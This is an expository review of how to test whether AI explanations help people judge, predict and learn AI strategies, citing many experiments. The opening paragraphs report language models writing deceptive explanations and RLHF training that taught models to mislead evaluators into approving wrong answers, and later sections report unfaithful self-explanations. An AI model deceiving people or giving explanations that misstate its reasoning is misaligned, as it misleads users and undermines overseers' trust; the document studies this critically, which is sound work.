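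These explanations all defended what the model had predicted. Danry and colleagues (2025) instead tested explanations that a language model had written to deceive. In their trial, 589 people judged whether news headlines were true, with help from an AI system that sometimes labelled them wrongly. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and strengthened belief in false headlines more than a wrong label alone did. Explanations with obviously faulty logic were less effective. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, arguments for the truth won over more of the people who had started out wrong. A possible reason for the difference is that honest explanations often confirm what people already think, so they have less to change than deceptive ones do.

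Training can have a similar result without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. The models answered questions about a long text and wrote programs. The training did not make them better at either task, but it made people more likely to approve their wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. In signal detection terms, the false alarm rate went up. The models were small even for 2024, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current systems.

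### Placebos and wrong explanations as controls

A control group that gets no explanation also reads less, spends less time on the problem, and never has the experience of being given a reason. Some of these differences could change people's judgment regardless of what the explanation contains.

A 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues shows that a reason can win agreement even when it gives no information. A researcher asked people waiting at a photocopier to let her go first with five pages. When she gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she said that she was in a rush, 94% did. When she said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed. With twenty pages, the empty reason no longer helped, and 24% agreed with or without it.

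An experimenter might use a *placebo explanation*, text that looks like an explanation but carries no useful information, for much the same reason that medical researchers give part of their sample a pill with no active ingredient. For the repair shop, it could read: "The system compared thousands of possible schedules and chose the one that best balances the needs of the business." It should match the real explanation in length, tone and apparent effort. Eiband and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a meal recommender. People who read placebo explanations reported about as much trust as people who read real ones, though only 30 people took part across the three groups.

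Another control, a deliberately wrong explanation, tests whether an explanation's content affects how people act. For example, the owner might read that Rosa is idle in the mornings because her lift is out of service until noon. This is specific and plausible, but the owner could find out that it is false by looking at the lift. Researchers can then compare her answers with those of owners who read the true explanation.

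Suppose four groups of owners read either the true explanation, the false one, the placebo or nothing, and then judge a set of good and bad schedules. If the placebo raises acceptance as much as the true explanation, the increase comes from the presence of text. If only the true explanation improves owners' ability to tell good schedules from bad (*d′*), its content informed them. If the false one improves it just as much, either the owners worked things out from the schedules themselves or the questions don't depend on the explanation's content. If owners accept the false explanation without looking at the lift, their acceptance of the true one does little to verify it.

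Palod and colleagues had no placebo condition, so they can't rule out that any long text would have raised *d′* somewhat by keeping people on the problem longer. Their one-sided justifications are closer to the other control. Half of them defended wrong answers, and people accepted 58% of those answers.

### When explanations improve judgment

Explanations seem most useful when they give readers something to check. Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations rarely help people make better decisions with an AI's advice, because few let them verify the answer. Experiments with language models fit this idea. According to Palod and colleagues, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones. For the schedule, the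 most useful line in the explanation might be the one listing which logbook pages the owner should open.

An explanation may also teach people about the model without affecting what they decide. Martens and colleagues (2025), whom Marusich and colleagues discuss, turned technical charts about a model's predictions into short stories. Readers tended to score much higher on tests of how well they understood the model's reasoning, but their agreement with the model did not change. A study that measured only agreement would have missed this improvement.

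Experts tend to get more out of explanations than novices, according to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments. The kind of expertise matters. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that only machine learning experts benefited from explanations of how a model had learned. Yet knowing about AI doesn't make people critical readers. In a study described by *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted trust in explanations that contained numbers. Chromik and colleagues mention data scientists who took their own tools' charts at face value and so overlooked faults in the data.

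Knowledge of the subject is probably more useful. The exam experiment allows a rough comparison, since Palod and colleagues asked people before each problem whether they could solve it. People who said they knew the answer at once judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation, and no type of explanation improved on that. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time judged 47.4% correctly without an explanation and 64.0% with arguments for and against. Those who said they couldn't solve it judged 46.7% correctly without an explanation, 56.7% with the same arguments, and 51.2% with the one-sided justification. These subgroups are smaller than the full conditions, so the percentages are even less certain.

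The pattern makes sense, though, because people with some knowledge can follow an argument far enough to notice where it goes wrong. Those who already know the answer don't need an explanation, and those who know very little can't check one. When a strategy is unfamiliar, nobody knows the answer at once, so an experienced mechanic reading about Rosa's mornings is in much the same position as a student who might have solved the problem with more time.

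## Can people predict what the strategy will do after reading the explanation?

Mechanics who understand why Rosa waits in the mornings should be able to predict what the schedule will have her do next. Prediction is the easiest of the three abilities to test because researchers can check the answers against the system's output. But the result depends heavily on which cases they ask about and what they compare the scores with.

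### What people have to predict

In *forward prediction*, people predict what will happen in a new case. The owner might read when the vans will come in next Friday, then say what Rosa will be doing at ten. In *counterfactual prediction*, the researcher changes a case people have already seen. Suppose the delivery rounds ended at noon last Tuesday and Rosa was idle at eleven. The researcher might ask what the schedule would have had her doing at eleven if the rounds had ended at ten. The correct answer is that she would have been repairing an ordinary car.

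Both questions are about the system's actions. A researcher can also ask about their consequences, such as how many vans would have missed the two-hour promise on Tuesday if Rosa had started on a gearbox at nine. The answer depends on how long repairs take and how often vans break down, so the researcher needs records, a simulation or a trial to check it. The experiments below ask about actions or aims, which are easier to check.

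Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed both kinds of test. In their forward task, people saw a case together with its explanation and predicted the model's answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, objected that many explanations give the answer away. They put the explained cases and the test cases in separate sets and used this procedure:

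1. Participants study 16 cases with the model's answers but no explanations.
2. Without looking back, they predict the model's answers to 16 or 32 new cases. This is the baseline.
3. They study the first 16 cases again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the same new cases again, and the researchers compare the two scores.

In the counterfactual version of the test, participants see a case and the model's answer to it, then predict the model's answer to an altered version of the case. They predict first without an explanation of the original answer, then with one.

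Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations. But by then participants have also had more practice and more time with the material, so a control group should do both rounds without explanations.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students, who made 2,166 predictions about models that classified film reviews or estimated people's incomes. Only two improvements were statistically significant. Listing the facts that pushed each income prediction up or down raised accuracy by 11 percentage points. Showing a similar known case raised counterfactual accuracy by 9.5 points but lowered forward accuracy by 2.6, though that drop could easily be chance. In twenty such comparisons, about one would be expected to pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if none of the explanations helped. The students' ratings of the explanations did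 not predict whether they would answer correctly.

### Measuring the gain

Let *A*₀ be people's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it. The *simulatability gain* is the difference:

gain = *A*₁ − *A*₀

The same gain can mean different things at different baselines. Someone who goes from 50% to 55% has removed a tenth of their errors, while someone who goes from 90% to 95% has removed half. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which uses language models as the predictors, introduces a normalised gain to allow for this:

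normalised gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

Normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that people achieved, so the two examples score 10% and 50%. It is negative if the explanation misled people. It is unstable when the baseline is close to 100%. A drop of one percentage point from a 98% baseline gives a normalised gain of −50%.

### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested GPT-4's explanations of its own answers on 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the question. For example, GPT-4 had said that a bowling alley could not replace its pins with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars, and participants predicted whether it would still say no if someone modified the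 Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before choosing yes or no. In a second phase, they also read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

There were 50 original questions, each with seven altered versions. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, on a scale where 4 meant "confident" and 5 meant "very confident".

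The normalised gain is 0.020 / 0.386, or about 5%, and it may be due to chance. Hong and Roth report 100 judgments for each of the seven kinds of alteration, or about 700 per phase. The standard error of the first accuracy is therefore √(0.614 × 0.386 / 700), or 1.8 percentage points. The second accuracy has almost the same standard error, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, which is larger than the 2.0-point rise.

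This calculation treats all the judgments as independent. The comparison is more precise if the same people judged the same questions twice. But even then, the rise of 14 correct answers would be statistically significant only if about 50 or fewer of the 700 answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Also, the explanations always came in the second phase, so practice could account for some of the rise in both accuracy and confidence.

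Hong and Roth's human results don't support their conclusion that explanations "consistently improve" prediction for people as well as for language models. The last column below is based on how often the model's answer changed in their larger set of questions, so it only roughly matches the questions people saw.

| How the question was altered | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Correct by repeating the earlier answer |
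|---|---|---|---|
| A word such as "all" became "some" | 82% | 84% | 60% |
| Another term replaced the key term | 76% | 80% | 60% |
| Extra facts added | 76% | 82% | 65% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 48% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% | 47% |

With 100 judgments behind each percentage, none of the changes in a single row is distinguishable from chance.

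### When an explanation helps with a new case

Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction. According to Hong and Roth, explanations helped when they contained a criterion that the model also applied to the altered question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheap school lunches to eligible American students. A participant focused on eligibility and reasoned that the model would answer as if few students were guaranteed a lunch.

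Explanations were much less useful when the alteration changed something they hadn't covered. GPT-4 had argued that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The altered question changed the conditions, and a participant could no longer tell what GPT-4 would answer. Hase and Bansal describe a similar failure with a film review. The explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason the model had classed the review as positive. The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the explanation no longer applied.

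A vivid detail can also mislead readers. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would classify police work as dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how people abandon a correct first guess because of a plausible detail that doesn't determine the model's answer.

The Oscars explanation could support either prediction. GPT-4 wrote that Oscars differ from pins in shape and that bowling would probably damage them. Modifying the Oscars removes the first reason but not the second, and the explanation doesn't show which mattered more. People can also disagree about whether an explanation covers a case. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), the altered question was "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some annotators thought the explanation was enough to predict the model's answer because it showed that the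 model compared lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation gave no lifespan for either animal.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* counts accuracy only on cases where the explanation implies an answer. Hase and Bansal require a prediction for every case, since otherwise an explanation that covers very few cases can get an excellent score. Requiring a prediction every time seems better for someone about to approve a strategy, because the strategy will also act in cases the explanation doesn't cover.

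### How the choice of cases changes the result

Some cases are so easy that an explanation can do little to improve predictions. When Hong and Roth changed only a word such as "all", participants were already right 82% of the time. Many expected the same answer again, and the explanation confirmed this. A gain of two points there doesn't show that the explanation was poor.

Other cases test what people know about the world. If the question is whether people in Brazil commonly speak Portuguese, anyone who knows the answer can predict what a competent model will say without understanding how it works. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. But their models were right more than 80% of the time in ordinary use, so participants saw far more errors than a user would.

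Background knowledge is less of a problem with an unfamiliar strategy, though even an unusual poker program will sometimes bet as a professional would. People who know ordinary poker could predict those bets without the explanation. A tester should ask about the hands in which the program overbets and similar hands in which it doesn't.

People can also do well by assuming that the model will repeat its earlier answer. Hase and Bansal controlled for this by ensuring that the model's answer stayed the same in half of the altered cases, so someone who always predicted the original answer would score 50%. In the table above, predicting the earlier answer works best on the three kinds of question that people also found easiest. People scored higher than this method on those questions, so they must have been using something else as well. On questions where an assumption was reversed, people scored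 36%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Their expectations of GPT-4's answers were systematically wrong, and the explanations barely corrected them.

Who writes the cases also matters. Hong and Roth told the language models to write follow-up questions whose answers they could confidently guess from the original answer. People correctly predicted the answers to GPT-4's questions only 46% of the time, so cases that a language model writes to be predictable may not be predictable to people.

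Hong and Roth regard the alterations that produce larger gains as the more informative tests. This is reasonable for comparing two explanations, since a test on which nobody improves can't distinguish between them. But relying on these alterations would exaggerate how much explanations help in general. A tester can estimate that only from cases like those people will actually face.

### Predicting agents that learned by trial and error

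GPT-4 is an old model, and answering factual questions involves little strategy. Experiments with game-playing agents are more relevant because these agents learn to choose sequences of actions through reinforcement learning.

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) showed 81 people a map on which an agent had to reach a green square. Some coloured shapes were dangerous to the agent, but participants didn't know which. They first predicted whether the agent would go up or down, and the researchers arranged the dangers so that everyone was wrong. Participants then saw the correct route and predicted the agent's route on two more maps.

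One group also read explanations, such as "going up feels safer", that named the blue obstacles as the danger. The researchers produced these by training extra models alongside the agent to track how strongly each source of reward or penalty affected it. In this group, 18 of 21 people (86%) predicted both routes correctly, compared with 11 of 20 (55%) in the group that saw only the correct routes, a normalised gain of 68%. Two other groups saw the agent's numerical estimates of future reward. Of the people who saw these as a coloured map, 63% got both routes right, as did 67% of those who saw averages for the two routes. The difference between the group that read explanations and the group that saw only the correct routes was the only statistically significant one.

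The gain is large partly because the explanation gave people the one fact they needed. Someone who knows that the agent avoids blue obstacles can work out most of its routes, whereas people who saw only a route had to guess what it was avoiding. This fits Hong and Roth's finding that a criterion helps if it also applies to the next case.

In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) had participants watch two agents that could walk around a small grid, chop down trees and walls, and shoot a dragon. For each agent, participants saw ten situations and, as explanations, altered versions in which the agent would have acted differently. They then predicted the agent's action in ten other situations, without the explanations in front of them. The altered versions came from one of two methods. RACCER picks situations that the agent could easily reach in play, while *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler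 and colleagues, 2023) generates altered images of the game, some of which turned out to be impossible on the grid.

The 63 people who saw RACCER's examples predicted 76.2% of actions correctly, and the 58 who saw the rival method's predicted 70.9%. The difference is statistically significant. But no group watched the agents without an explanation, so both methods may have helped, or people may have learned most of what they knew from the ten actions they watched.

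*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) asked participants to identify an agent's aims instead of its next action. The agents drove on a simulated motorway and differed in how much reward they got for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right. Participants watched a video of what the car did alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action. They then said which of two kinds of reward the agent prioritized.

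Among 115 people, those who saw only ordinary clips of the driving got 31% of these comparisons right. Those who had the videos of alternative outcomes got 42%, those who had a bar chart of the rewards the agent expected got 45%, and those who had both got 64%. Amitai and colleagues describe 42% and 45% as better than random, which can only be true if people had more than two answers to choose from.

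In a second study, 49 people tried all three explanations. They again did best with the combination, but 26 ranked it last, and their confidence did not differ significantly between explanations. The choice of cases also mattered. When Amitai and colleagues showed less informative moments of driving, people still did better than chance only with the combined explanation.

People would not have struggled to find any of these agents' strategies themselves. Avoiding danger and taking an efficient route are familiar ideas that a few words can convey. People would probably do worse at predicting a strategy they have no ready concept for.

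### Predicting moves without knowing why they work

Gajcin and Dusparic also asked participants which agent they would choose to keep costs down and which to finish quickly. One agent walked around walls because chopping them down was expensive, and the other chopped through them to save time. People who had seen RACCER's examples chose correctly 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Those who had seen the rival method's examples scored 59%, which was not significantly different. Participants could predict most of what the agents did but could not reliably tell which agent suited which goal.

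Huber and colleagues found a similar gap with Pac-Man. They trained three agents to pursue different rewards and asked 81 people which objects mattered most to each. People who saw altered images made by the researchers' own method identified the right object for an average of 1.65 of the three agents, compared with 1.18 for people who saw altered images from an earlier method and 0.8 for people who saw only the original images. Neither kind of altered image made people significantly better at choosing which agent would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that people often assume an agent that survives longer will score more, although an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. A participant could know that an agent hunts blue ghosts and predict that it will turn towards one, but still expect the more cautious agent to score more.

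## Can AI models take the test in place of people?

Testing people is slow and expensive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covers 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. Predicting each model's answer once with an explanation and once without takes 252,000 predictions. A person making one prediction a minute, eight hours a day, would need 525 working days. The researchers instead used *AI stand-ins*, which are language models that take a prediction test in place of people.

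Using AI models in place of people also avoids a problem in Hase and Bansal's study, where students predicted the same cases twice and may have improved through practice. A model can make its second attempt with no memory of the first.

### What would have to hold for people

How closely stand-ins need to resemble people depends on what a researcher wants to know. A researcher choosing the better of two explanations only needs stand-ins that do better with the same one people would. Estimating how many shop owners will predict the schedule correctly requires stand-ins that gain about as much from the explanation as owners do. Finding the questions owners will get wrong requires stand-ins that make the same mistakes.

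Research on using models to simulate people in other kinds of experiment has had mixed results. Even *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) acknowledges that models' answers have matched people's in a variety of studies. But simulations may get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong, according to work reviewed in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026). *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which simulated participants are more accurate than real people. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) finds that models' answers vary with the wording of a question and the order of the options. It concludes that anyone using models to make claims about people has to show by experiment that the models' answers resemble people's.

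### Explanations that help stand-ins, and some that mislead them

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions with two possible answers and explained their choices. For most questions, the model read a short profile and judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. The researchers then picked another profile from the same data that differed in at most two features. Using real data excluded implausible cases, such as an executive on a very low salary. Five stand-ins for people predicted the model's answer for the second profile, with and without its explanation of the first answer.

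Explanations improved average prediction accuracy for all 18 models. The normalised gain, or the share of the possible improvement achieved, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%.

In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five stand-ins were wrong after reading the explanation. The paper calls these explanations highly misleading. But the count includes any cases the stand-ins would have got wrong without the explanation, so the explanations probably caused the errors in fewer cases.

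One example is a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can go straight on into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also gave a principle against actively causing harm and also swerved after the swap. The men died in both versions. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted the second choice wrongly.

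Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be chance. But explanations of these dilemmas were poor overall. Their average normalised gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes, and for one model, Gemma 3 12B, the explanations made predictions considerably worse.

Some of the overall gain may not carry over to people. Without an explanation, the stand-ins wrongly predicted that the model's answer would change in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. People may not need this correction, since many of Hong and Roth's participants expected the same answer again even without an explanation.

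The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (Claude instead of GPT, for instance) that had given the same answer. Between 88% and 95% of the normalised gain remained. The researchers emphasise the lost portion as evidence that models have some self-knowledge, but most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could supply without access to how the first had reached its answer.

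### Passing the test without the explanation

A stand-in may also predict well because it learned about the subject in training. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having stand-ins predict how small text classifiers, such as one that matches biographies to occupations, would label new texts.

The classifier had mislabelled half of the texts in each sample, so a stand-in that always gave the true label would score about 50%. Yet stand-ins that saw only the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several sets of texts. For every hundred texts, they must have matched at least 20 of the classifier's 50 mistakes, even if they matched all 50 of its correct labels. Presumably both models mislabel some texts in the same way, so a stand-in could often arrive at the classifier's answer by classifying the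 text itself.

With this shortcut available, the content of an explanation made little difference. For one classifier, one method of explanation listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as signs of a dentist. Another method listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Stand-ins averaged 71.2% with either method when choosing between dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explanations helped most where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Telling the stand-ins to copy the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

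If the possible answers are "Class 0" and "Class 1" instead of the real class names, a stand-in that recognises a surgeon's biography still has to use the examples and explanations to work out which class to choose. But an explanation can reveal the names. Poché and colleagues tested explanations that only matched each numbered class to its real name. These contain no information about how the classifier recognises a surgeon, yet they beat every genuine method in the comparison. Once an explanation reveals that Class 0 means surgeons, a stand-in can go back to classifying the texts itself. Banning the word "surgeon" wouldn't solve this, because a synonym reveals just as much.

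Poché and colleagues recommend testing many cases that the classifier got wrong, since knowing the right answer doesn't help predict the classifier's answer there. They also recommend including a control explanation that only leaks the label, which genuine explanations must outperform, and choosing tasks too new or difficult for a stand-in to solve without explanations. They advise reporting results separately for several stand-ins, preferably capable ones, and repeating the test often enough to distinguish small effects from chance. Their own stand-ins were small and did not reason before answering. Larger models might use explanations better, but they can also solve more tasks without them.

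An unfamiliar strategy doesn't necessarily prevent this shortcut, because the strategy may be unfamiliar only to people. Current models are trained on years of discussion of overbets, so a stand-in might predict many of Libratus's bets in situations that would have baffled a professional in 2017. Similarly, a model that can schedule the repair shop's work well may predict that Rosa will be idle at ten without the explanation.

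### Results that depend on the stand-in and the task

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker stand-ins by 11 to 12 percentage points and that of the two stronger ones by about 5. The stronger ones had less room to improve, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because their normalised gain was also lower (just under a quarter, compared with about a third).

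Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found explanations that helped weak AI stand-ins and harmed strong ones. They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and tested its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave 30 answers about the range of numbers a piece of code could produce, and 26 were wrong. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30.

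The researchers trained two models on such findings so that they would explain their own behaviour. Five stand-ins then predicted whether particular edits would change what the models did. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. The trained models' explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. They improved the predictions of weak stand-ins, probably because these had little else to base their predictions on. Strong stand-ins did better with no explanation.

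Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may be less favourable than those of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because they studied odd behaviour in open-ended conversations, while that paper used decisions about structured profiles. Whatever the reason, a researcher would have approved the trained explanations after testing them only on weak stand-ins, but rejected them after testing them only on strong ones. It isn't clear which group a shop owner would resemble, since she may know more than either about repairs and much less about how a language model behaves.

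The kind of explanation matters too. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had three small models answer questions about a passage of text. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table gives the range of gains across the three models.

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
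| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from the information it contained about the passage. Reasoning by one model, Llama 3, added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other models' answers. In one successful prediction, the reasoning pointed out that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine. The new question was when that office was founded, so the reasoning came close to giving away the answer.

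This ranking doesn't hold in other studies. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations averaging 135 words helped more than reasoning traces averaging 722 words. In the earlier experiment by Hong and Roth, on general-knowledge questions, stand-ins gained about equally from step-by-step reasoning and from explanations written afterwards. A developer therefore can't assume that the best kind of explanation for one task will be best for another, even if only stand-ins will read it.

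### How closely stand-ins match people

In the earlier experiment, a stand-in also predicted GPT-4's answers to the same questions as the 28 volunteers. Its predictions matched the volunteers' 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Coin tosses would have matched half the time. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, so a stand-in that always knew GPT-4's answer would have matched them at those rates. Agreement of about 60% is therefore poor evidence that the stand-in thought like the volunteers or made the same mistakes.

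The gains differed even more. Across the larger set of questions that Hong and Roth gave only to stand-ins, explanations improved accuracy by about 31 percentage points for the weaker of two stand-ins and 15 for the stronger. The volunteers improved by 2 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the stand-ins also predicted the answers of two other models. Some of their gain may also come from attempting more questions, since they didn't have to guess every time, while the volunteers always had to choose yes or no. Still, with a standard error of about 2.6 points, the volunteers' true gain was probably below 8 points, roughly half the stronger stand-in's gain.

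### Where stand-ins are useful

Stand-ins are most useful for finding false explanations. The explanation about the self-driving car is a poor guide to GPT-5.2's choices whoever reads it, so the researchers could criticise it without assuming anything about people. When several stand-ins make the same wrong prediction after reading an explanation, a person can check whether the explanation is at fault. This lets a developer search thousands of explanations for a few worth checking, but it can't guarantee that the rest are sound. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns that its measure is an average, which may not be enough where a single failure would be serious.

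AI models can also help a researcher improve a test before paying anyone to take it, which is how *UnexpectedParrots* uses simulated participants. If the models answer a question about the repair shop correctly without the explanation, owners may be able to as well, and the researcher should try it on a few of them. If the models do as well with a text written to give away the answer without explaining anything as they do with the real explanation, the question needs rewriting.

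If the researcher has ruled out these shortcuts, a gain among stand-ins suggests that an explanation contains usable information, but people may still not take it in. A stand-in has the full text available for every prediction, while an owner may read it once between customers and forget much of it. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident while their predictions hardly improved, and a researcher can't detect that effect from stand-ins' accuracy. A researcher has to test owners to find out whether they have learned the strategy well enough to use it on Friday without the explanation.

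## Can people use the strategy on new cases once the AI is gone?

The taxi shop question is an example of a *transfer test*, in which people must use a strategy on new cases without the AI or its explanation.

### Near and far transfer

In *near transfer*, a new case has the same form as the ones people learned from but different details. For example, the owner might plan next Friday's work, or plan the work of a shop with eight mechanics. In *far transfer*, the new case looks quite different and only the underlying idea carries over. A hospital manager who keeps one surgeon free for emergencies is using the idea behind Rosa's mornings. The boundary is not sharp, and the taxi shop lies somewhere in between. Far transfer is usually harder. *The causal effects of artificial intelligence use on metacognition*, a study of AI tutoring, found the clearest gains on new cases within the same skill,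 and weak gains when the topic changed or time had passed.

If the AI is still available during the test, people can copy it, and their score mostly measures how good the AI is. If the AI is gone but they still have its explanation, they can look up the rule each time, so the test doesn't show whether they have learned it.

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. Participants sorted six buildings alone, then twelve with or without AI help, then six new ones alone. The AI's answers were always right. Some participants also read an explanation, which was correct for one group and incorrect for another. The incorrect explanations pointed to features that were visible in the photograph but didn't belong to the style. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language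 model graded the descriptions.

| Help with the twelve buildings | Correct before | Correct with help | Correct afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Everyone who had AI help did at least 20 percentage points worse without it. The group with correct explanations did best afterwards, but it had started with the highest score. It improved by 13.7 points, while the group that saw only the answers improved by 13.8. People therefore don't seem to have learned more from the correct explanations than from twelve correct answers.

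Spitzer and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone. People who read incorrect explanations still improved by 11.2 points, and their final accuracy was not significantly lower than any other group's. Spitzer and colleagues cite the steep drop in this group's accuracy when the help ended, but accuracy fell by nearly the same amount among people who had seen only the AI's answers.

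People who had read incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the answers, though not significantly worse than people who had no help. They sorted buildings about as well as the answer-only group but had a poorer idea of what distinguished the styles. Similarly, an owner who believes the false explanation about Rosa's lift may write good schedules at first but bad ones after somebody repairs the lift.

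### A strategy that people almost never find

Many people can already recognise Art Deco. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a game designed around a strategy that people hardly ever discover. Players make ten moves through a network of 12 points, and each link between two points is worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400. They can see only the links that leave their current position.

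A player who avoids losses can collect at most 200 per move, or 10 × 200 = 2,000 over ten moves. The links worth 400 become available only after at least three losses of 50. A player who takes those losses immediately can score 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650. A small AI system learned this strategy in about five minutes through reinforcement learning on 20,000 games. People tend to avoid the losses. One participant wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

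The experiment had 1,155 participants in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, AI players filled three of the eight places in the first generation. The other 15 were entirely human. From the second generation on, every participant went through four stages:

1. They played two networks alone.
2. They saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI.
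3. On each of four networks, they watched a replay of that player's moves, repeated the moves, tried the network themselves and compared the results.
4. They played four new networks alone, and the next generation could learn from these games.

The last stage tests near transfer. Participants also wrote down their strategy, but the next generation never saw these descriptions, so the strategy could spread only by demonstration.

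In the human-only populations, one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others then learned it. In 9 of the 15 populations that began with AI players, people kept using it in every later generation. In the other six, it had died out by the last generation.

A population counted as having kept the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so the figure of 9 in 15 is a poor measure of how the typical participant did. Average scores are a better measure. The generation that could learn directly from the AI players averaged about 1,890 points, compared with 1,480 for the same generation in human-only populations. The last generation, which could learn only from other people, averaged about 1,810 points in the populations that had included AI players and 1,590 in the human-only ones.

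About 40% of the people who learned in populations that began with AI players described a strategy of deliberately accepting losses (roughly 30% to 50%, depending on the generation), up from under 3% before they watched anyone. But some people described the strategy without using it. In the first generation of the human-only populations, seven of 120 people wrote something that counted as the strategy, such as "you have to reduce some points to gain some", but still scored poorly.

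### Following a rule without understanding it

Players could do well in this game by following the rule "take a loss whenever you can". The losses occurred only on the way to the valuable links, so the rule did no harm once a player reached them. Brinkmann and colleagues also ran two simple programs on every network, one that always took the largest immediate reward and one that always took losses first. They discarded the networks on which the first program did better, about 9% of the total.

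So every network in the experiment fit the pattern. Someone who understood why it helps to take early losses would score the same as someone who had only learned the habit. A pilot study had included some of the exceptions, and they confused participants. Restoring them wouldn't have tested understanding fairly either, because players couldn't see the links ahead and so couldn't tell which networks were exceptions.

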